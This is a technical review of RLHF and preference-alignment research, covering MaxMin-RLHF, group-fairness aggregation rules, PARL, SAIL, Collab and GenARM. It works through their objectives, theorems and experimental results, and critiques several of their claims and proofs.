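Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many extra comparisons it takes to identify the worst-off group. The number grows like $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups, so halving the gap requires 16 times as many comparisons. In their proof, the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread responses. That can't be right in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards may change which group is worst off but leaves every group's best policy, and so its entropy, unchanged.

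### Comparing scores between groups

The same shift causes a problem for MaxMin itself. Subtracting 1 from all of group 2's rewards in the earlier example makes A, B and C worth −1, 0 and −0.4 to that group. This doesn't change anyone's preferences because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, only differences in reward affect the Bradley–Terry probabilities. But group 2's reward is now never higher than group 1's, so MaxMin chooses B, group 2's favourite response.

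One reply is to restrict the reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and they say this makes the groups comparable. But it does so only because the choice of features then sets the zero point.

A better reply is to adjust the rewards before comparing them. Wang and colleagues subtract from each group's reward the quantity

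$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_u(y,x)/\beta}\big],$$

which is the best score that any policy could achieve for that group on that prompt. A group's adjusted score is then zero under its own best policy and negative under any other. It is exactly minus the alignment gap, so maximising the lowest adjusted score means minimising the largest alignment gap. Shifting a group's rewards no longer has any effect, and the example gives C again.

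This fixes the zero point but not the units. The Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently people choose, and a person may be very consistent about something trivial. In the earlier short-answer example, the policy with equal gaps writes the short answer 64% of the time, although four-fifths of the population lean towards the long one.

A related worry is that a small or extreme group can steer the result. If a third group, of any size, gets a reward of 0.2 from B and nothing from the other responses, the best policy under the original rule writes B five times in six and A the rest of the time. Group 1's reward falls from 0.6 to 0.17 so that the third group's can rise from 0 to 0.17. An egalitarian may accept this on the grounds that those with least have the first claim. If the aim is instead to minimise the largest gap, C remains the choice, because it leaves the third group 0.2 below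 its best possible score and the other two groups 0.4 below theirs.

Developers must also choose **the number of groups** in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a mixture with enough groups can approximate any population, but each extra group leaves less data for the others, and the lowest of many noisy scores is often low only because of noise. It is a point in MaxMin's favour that splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the result, though splitting off a few unusual users can change it completely.

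The algorithm also needs several choices from each person. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, because each response wins half the time in both cases. With one choice each, MaxMin's clustering step would sort people by what they chose. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the types of people in the population.

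### Is it better to train on one group at a time?

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) criticise MaxMin for considering only the worst-off group in each round. They compared three ways of combining group scores: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive mix that gives more weight to groups with low recent scores. They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict how different groups answer survey questions.

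The adaptive mix had higher average and worst-group scores than the minimum for all three models on questions put to people in different countries. Its worst-group score was up to 28% higher than with plain averaging. Results for US demographic groups were mixed. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, the minimum scored slightly higher than the adaptive mix for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but much lower on average (0.434 against 0.499). The target answers came from another model's predictions of each group's survey responses, so the reliability of these scores depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

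It is surprising that a method designed to raise the lowest score does worse on it. The likely cause is that training jumps from group to group, which is a less stable way to find the worst-case weights than adjusting all the weights gradually.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness using three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of groups. They compared each model's lowest win rate against the reference model across the three goals. With $\beta=0.1$ this was 44.6% for MaxMin, 44.8% for an equal-weight average of separately trained models, and 46.3% for their own method. With $\beta=0.5$ the figures were 46.1%, 50.0% and 53.1%. In both settings the MaxMin model did worse than the reference on at least one goal. However, MaxMin used different reward models from the other two methods, so the rule itself may not be the cause.

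### What are the alternatives?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin with several alternatives that make the choice of aggregation rule explicit, and warns that some of this work is not yet settled practice. If we again ignore the KL penalty, the alternatives give quite different answers in the 80/20 example.

| Rule | What the model writes | Group 1's score | Group 2's score |
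|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by group size | A | 1 | 0 |
| Nash learning (pairwise voting) | A | 1 | 0 |
| Favourites in proportion to group size | A 80%, B 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Largest product of everyone's scores | A 50%, C 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| MaxMin | C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalised | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging gives the highest total reward for a single policy. Another advantage is that adding a constant to one group's rewards never changes which response wins, though the groups' rewards must still be measured in the same units. Ordinary RLHF only approximates averaging, because it uses comparisons, which don't measure how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.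 This tends to favour compromises over responses that some people love and others hate. In the 80/20 example, the majority is large enough for A to win anyway.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats when people compare their responses, without using a reward model. If the pooled preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it chooses among the three responses at random, whereas a single reward cannot match all three preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that it also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each person makes one comparison. But neither property protects a minority. In the example, A beats B in 64% of pooled comparisons and C in 55%, so Nash learning always writes A.

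Proportional rules give each group influence that matches its size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does this without predefined groups, by choosing a set of reward models so that the share scoring a response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Alternating between the groups' favourites can be wasteful, though. Maximising the product of the groups' scores, known as Nash welfare, gives group 1 the same 0.8 and group 2 a little more. Like MaxMin, Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero point. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin as the extreme case of an adjustable family of rules, so developers can also choose an intermediate rule.

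Personalisation avoids the trade-off by giving different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose an algorithm that learns one policy with the user's groups, which may overlap, as an input. In a test with people's real ratings of four coffees, they trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. They divided the welfare of the best single policy for each group by the welfare the group got, so lower is better. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which means the group got about 93% of the benchmark instead of 78%.

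Tailoring the model to a user's groups is hard to improve on for matters of taste, such as coffee or the length of an answer. The system has to know those groups at the time of use, which Brodkey and colleagues think is realistic for services that store custom instructions and past conversations. Tailoring doesn't help when people disagree about what the model should do for others, such as whether it should write insults about a third person. Those cases need one policy for everyone and a rule for choosing it.

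## How do Koppel's other papers align a model during training and while it writes?

Koppel's other alignment papers mostly assume that one reward describes what everybody wants and study how to optimize for it. PARL and SAIL train a policy on comparisons of its own behaviour. Collab and GenARM use decoding-time alignment, which steers a language model's choice of tokens while it writes, without changing its weights. Of the four, only GenARM offers a direct way to serve people who want different things.

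### PARL: when the reward changes its own data

Researchers who train robots on human preferences often collect comparisons in rounds. They train a policy on the current reward model, ask people to compare pairs of the robot's runs, refit the reward model and repeat. Each new reward model produces a new policy and new runs, so changing the reward model also changes the data used to judge it. In *PARL*, an ICLR 2024 paper with Koppel as third of seven authors, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier methods ignore this dependence.

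They write the whole process as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the outer choice is judged by the solution of an inner problem that depends on it:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[\log P_\nu(\text{the choice people made})\big],\qquad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Here $\nu$ is the reward model's parameters and $\theta$ is the policy's. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward. The outer problem is to find the reward that best predicts people's choices between two runs of that policy, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$.

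The gradient of the outer objective has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu\log P_\nu\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\nu\cdot\nabla_\nu\log\rho(\tau_0,\tau_1;\theta^*(\nu))\big].$$

The first is the ordinary one, which improves the predictions on the runs already collected. The second is new. It measures how a small change in the reward changes the probability $\rho$ of each pair of runs. To compute it, one has to know how the best policy moves when the reward moves. At the best policy the slope of the inner objective $V$ is zero, and it must be zero again after the reward changes, which gives

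$$\nabla_\nu\theta^*=-\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

The second factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply $V$ curves.

In each round, the algorithm, A-PARL, improves the policy for $K$ steps on the current reward, takes the result as an approximation of the best policy, and updates the reward once using both parts of the gradient. After $T$ rounds, it returns the latest reward and policy.

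Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots that walk, open a door or press a button. The comparisons came from programs rather than people. These simulated teachers choose according to the true reward, but with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes. The baselines were PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from preferences, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabelled data. Averaged over five training runs, which is few for this kind of experiment, A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines and performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. In one example from the middle of training, A-PARL's robot opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck.

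The theory is more limited. The main theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the outer objective by a constant divided by $T$. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a sample complexity, but they assume exact values for every gradient and second derivative, so $T$ counts reward updates. A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many runs or comparisons to collect. It also guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best reward.

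The proof also assumes that each reward has a unique best policy and that the curvature at that policy isn't zero. A softmax policy, the usual kind, generally fails this condition when it maximises reward alone. The best policy then takes one action with certainty. A softmax policy can approach that but never reach it, and the curvature shrinks to zero as it gets closer.

There is an error in the formula for the Hessian, too. Differentiating the paper's own policy gradient gives

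$$\nabla^2_\theta V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_h\Big(\sum_{j\le h}\nabla^2\log\pi_j+g_h g_h^{\mathsf T}\Big)\Big],\qquad g_h=\sum_{j\le h}\nabla\log\pi_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the probability of the action taken at step $j$. The paper leaves out $g_hg_h^{\mathsf T}$, which arises because the policy also determines which runs occur. The omission can change the sign of the answer. Take a policy that chooses once between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and whose only parameter is the log-odds of the first. If it picks the first action 20% of the time, the true second derivative is 0.096 and the paper's formula gives −0.032. The $1/T$ rate may survive, since the theorem takes correct derivatives for granted, but a program that used this formula could move the reward in the wrong direction.

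Later work replaces some of these assumptions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that in 2025 Gaur and others published the first sample bound for two-level problems of this kind with a non-convex inner problem. The number of samples grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, and the guarantee is still only local.

### SAIL: two levels become one

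Inverting a Hessian isn't feasible for a language model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, whose fifth of eight authors is Koppel, also warn that PARL's way of approximating the gradient can be arbitrarily inaccurate. Their paper, subtitled "Self-Improving Efficient Online Alignment of Large Language Models", avoids the problem by using the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF. With that penalty the inner problem has a unique and exact solution, and rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

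$$r(y,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves a problem with one level:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta\big],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

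where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains without a separate reward model, maximises the same expression on a fixed dataset. In SAIL the responses come from the model in training, which adds a term to the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\,F_\theta\big].$$

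This is PARL's extra term without the Hessian. Because $F_\theta$ is the log of the probability given to the actual winner, the term makes the model more likely to write pairs whose winner is easy to predict. Ding and colleagues see this as a benefit because it encourages exploration by pushing the two responses apart.

It also makes the learned reward less accurate. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the reference model writes each half the time, $\beta=1$, and people prefer A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. With the correct reward, the model writes A 88% of the time. Two sampled responses then differ in only 21% of cases, and when they are the same, the winner is random. The average prediction loss is 0.624. If the reward difference is 1.1 instead, the model writes A 75% of the time, the responses differ more often, and the loss falls to 0.590.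 Minimizing the loss therefore leads to a reward that understates how much people prefer A, because a model that writes the worse response more often produces comparisons that are easier to predict. Repeated training that ignores the extra term would recover the correct reward here, given enough comparisons.

The two-level gradient makes more sense when the outer objective is something the designer wants. In *PARL*, for example, the designer places a workbench so that a robot arm uses little energy, or sets taxes to raise social welfare. In RLHF, the outer objective only measures how well a reward predicts choices. The extra term may still help if contrasting responses are more informative when data are scarce, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

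### Can a model label its own comparisons?

Collecting new labels for new responses is expensive, so SAIL also lets the model supply some of them. A policy trained in this way implies a probability that one response beats another, $p_\theta=e^{F_\theta}$. The labels then come from a mixture:

$$q_\theta=\lambda\,p_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{off}},$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the preference probability in the original dataset and $\lambda$ is the share of labels that the model provides. Because the labels now depend on the model, the gradient has one more term.

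These labels contain no new information about people. With $\lambda=1$, the objective for a given pair of responses would reward the model for being certain, whether or not it was right. At smaller values, the original data only partly counteract this. In the earlier example with a short and a long answer, pooled comparisons favour the short answer 42% of the time. If the model supplies 30% of the labels and the extra term is at full strength, the best fit for that pair drops to 36.5%. SAIL fits one average reward to everyone, and self-labelling can shift it further towards the majority.

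Ding and colleagues tested three versions, DDP, DPP and DPR. They trained two chat models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), on the UltraFeedback dataset. The win rates are the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the better response in the dataset. They measured the extra training time on a smaller model.

| Method | Source of added responses | Source of added labels | Extra time over DPO | Win rate, Phi-3 | Win rate, Llama-3 |
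|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | – | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | Dataset | The model | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | The model | The model | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | The model | A separate reward model | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

New responses help most, and DPP beats DPO by 11 to 13 points without any outside labels. DDP does worse than DPO on Llama-3, although the paper concludes that all three versions outperform DPO on win rate. DDP also had the largest gap between the rewards of winning and losing responses, as expected from a method that makes the model more certain. The reported tests compare SAIL only with DPO and the original chat models, although the abstract claims an improvement over the best iterative methods. Ding and colleagues considered iterative DPO and PPO too slow to be main baselines.

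A 2026 retest by Wu and colleagues found a smaller advantage, with SAIL's win rate only 1 to 4 points above DPO's in four comparisons. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per comparison and an error of around 4 points for rates near 25%. Win rates alone can be misleading, though, because they don't separate ties from losses. On Phi-3, SAIL won 15% of the time and tied 60%, while DPO won 11% and tied 15%, so SAIL lost far less often.

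Wu and colleagues also found that SAIL had no proof of convergence, and that its objective is guaranteed to be dome-shaped only near the starting point. They add a second penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is large when the model stops writing things the reference model often writes. If the penalty is strong enough, the objective is dome-shaped throughout a bounded region, and the number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon$. The proof covers models in which only a final linear layer changes, so it doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty still raised SAIL's win rate by 2 to 15 points in the same four comparisons.

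They also tested the method on simulated robots. On door opening and walking, the penalised version had a larger standardised lead over plain SAIL than over PEBBLE. This suggests that plain SAIL did no better than PEBBLE on those tasks, although PARL's argument for the extra gradient term depends on beating PEBBLE at tasks of this kind.

### Collab: choosing among models at every token

Collab starts from several ready-made models and a target reward model, which someone has to choose. It requires no retraining. In the paper's running example, one model is good at conversation and another at chemistry, and Collab switches between them within a single answer.

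Choosing a token well requires knowing how it will affect the finished text. The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,z)$, is the expected final reward if token $z$ comes next after the text so far, $s$, and policy $\pi$ generates the rest. In practice, the Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, is unknown. If it were known, the solution to ordinary RLHF would apply to single tokens, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,z)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

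An earlier method, controlled decoding, has the unaligned reference model finish the text and uses the expected reward of the completed text instead. In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) get a better estimate from a model already trained on preferences, even if its training reward differed from the target. They reported up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. Koppel isn't an author, but five of the paper's seven authors worked with Koppel on *MaxMin-RLHF*.

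In *Collab*, Chakraborty and colleagues extend the idea to several models. Each model $j$ proposes its ten most likely tokens, and each proposal gets the score

$$J_j(s,z)=Q^{\pi_j}_{\text{target}}(s,z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The method adds the token with the highest score to the text, and every model then continues from there. Suppose the question is why salt water conducts electricity, and the answer so far is "Because it contains". With invented numbers, two proposals from each model and $\alpha=1$, the choice could look like this:

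| Model | Next token | Expected final reward | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | salt | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Chat | minerals | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry | ions | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Chemistry | salt | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

The next word is "ions". "Salt" has two scores because a different model would finish the sentence in each case. If the chemistry model were further from the reference model, with a penalty of 0.30, its best score would be 0.50 and the next word would be the chat model's "salt".

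Looking ahead like this takes a lot of computation. If two models each make ten proposals, even one trial completion per proposal means 20 completions per token, or 2,000 for a 100-token response.

The paper's theorem says that Collab's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

$$\min_j\Big[\delta_j+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}).$$

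Here $\delta_j$ is the largest difference between the target reward and the reward used to train model $j$, and $\rho^*$ and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of whole responses under the best policy and the reference model. The bound gets smaller when one of the models was trained on a reward close to the target. But developers usually can't calculate the bound, since the models' training rewards are hidden. Those rewards also have no fixed zero point, so $\delta_j$ can change while the model stays the same.

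The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over the best single model, although Chakraborty and colleagues say it does, because an upper limit on one method's shortfall doesn't show how large another's is. A simpler argument supports part of the claim. If the Q-functions are exact, the method considers every token and there is no KL penalty, then Collab picks a token after which one of its models can finish the text with at least as much expected reward as any model writing alone from that point. That model is still available at the next step, so the expected reward can't fall. Under these conditions, Collab does at least as well as any of its models writing alone, but the argument doesn't cover a single model steered by Transfer Q, the main baseline in the experiments.

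Collab achieved up to 1.56 times the average reward of that baseline. The ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on where the reward scale places zero. A rise from 0.50 to 0.78 is a factor of 1.56, but if 1 is added to every reward, the same rise is a factor of 1.19.

The other headline figure is a win-tie rate of 71.89%, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated Collab's response at least as highly as the alternative. Collab achieved this in one of seven set-ups, against the first of its two models using Transfer Q decoding alone. Across all seven, with 300 sampled prompts, its win-tie rates against single models ranged from 55% to 72%. The other baseline samples responses from the individual models and keeps the one with the highest target reward. Collab's rates against it ranged from 50% to 74%. All of these figures look better because ties count as successes, and at 50% Collab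 lost half the comparisons. Collab did poorly when switching between two similar models, so the gains seem to depend on having models with different strengths.

The diversity in *Collab* is among models. A developer could use one person's or one group's reward as the target, but the method has no procedure for choosing whose to use.

### GenARM: letting users set the weights

An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, which is why Collab needs so many trial completions. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, an ICLR 2025 paper with Koppel as third of seven authors, train a reward model that scores each token directly. It has the form of a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training uses ordinary comparisons of whole responses and adjusts these sums until the preferred responses tend to score higher. When the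 main model writes, it draws each token with probability

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

This takes one extra model evaluation per token and no trial completions.

To align a model with several goals, developers train a reward model for each goal and let each user set the weights. The last factor becomes a product, $\prod_i\pi_i^{\alpha_i/\beta}$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the main model is equally likely to begin a reply with "Sure" or "Sorry". A reward model for helpfulness gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while one for harmlessness gives "Sure" 10% and "Sorry" 90%. With equal weights and $\beta=1$, the reply begins with "Sure" 40% of the time. If a user puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the same models produce "Sure" 66% of the time.

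GenARM can therefore serve users who want different balances of goals, as long as developers have separate comparisons for each goal. When everyone must share one policy, somebody still has to choose the weights. The MaxMin objective could supply them. Its solution is also a weighted product, but GenARM would only approximate it because GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once per response.

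*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which GenARM's first author co-wrote, points out that running a separate reward model for every goal is slow. Models trained separately can also conflict when combined, so the output may not match the weights the user gave each goal. Lin, Jiang and colleagues train a single reward model that takes the weights as an input, and report that it needs less computation and matches the weights more closely. In their tests, a reward model with 7 billion parameters could guide a main model with 65 billion.

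The other recent evidence, from *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), is indirect. The paper classes GenARM as a form of emulated fine-tuning, in which smaller or separately trained models supply token rewards for a main model. Its own method needs only the versions of a single model from before and after DPO. Among the plausible next tokens, it picks the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. This method earned higher average rewards than an emulated fine-tuning baseline in all 24 combinations of six datasets and four models, with win rates from 52% to 89%. The baseline wasn't GenARM itself, but the result suggests that a model's own preference training can sometimes guide its writing well enough without a separate reward model.
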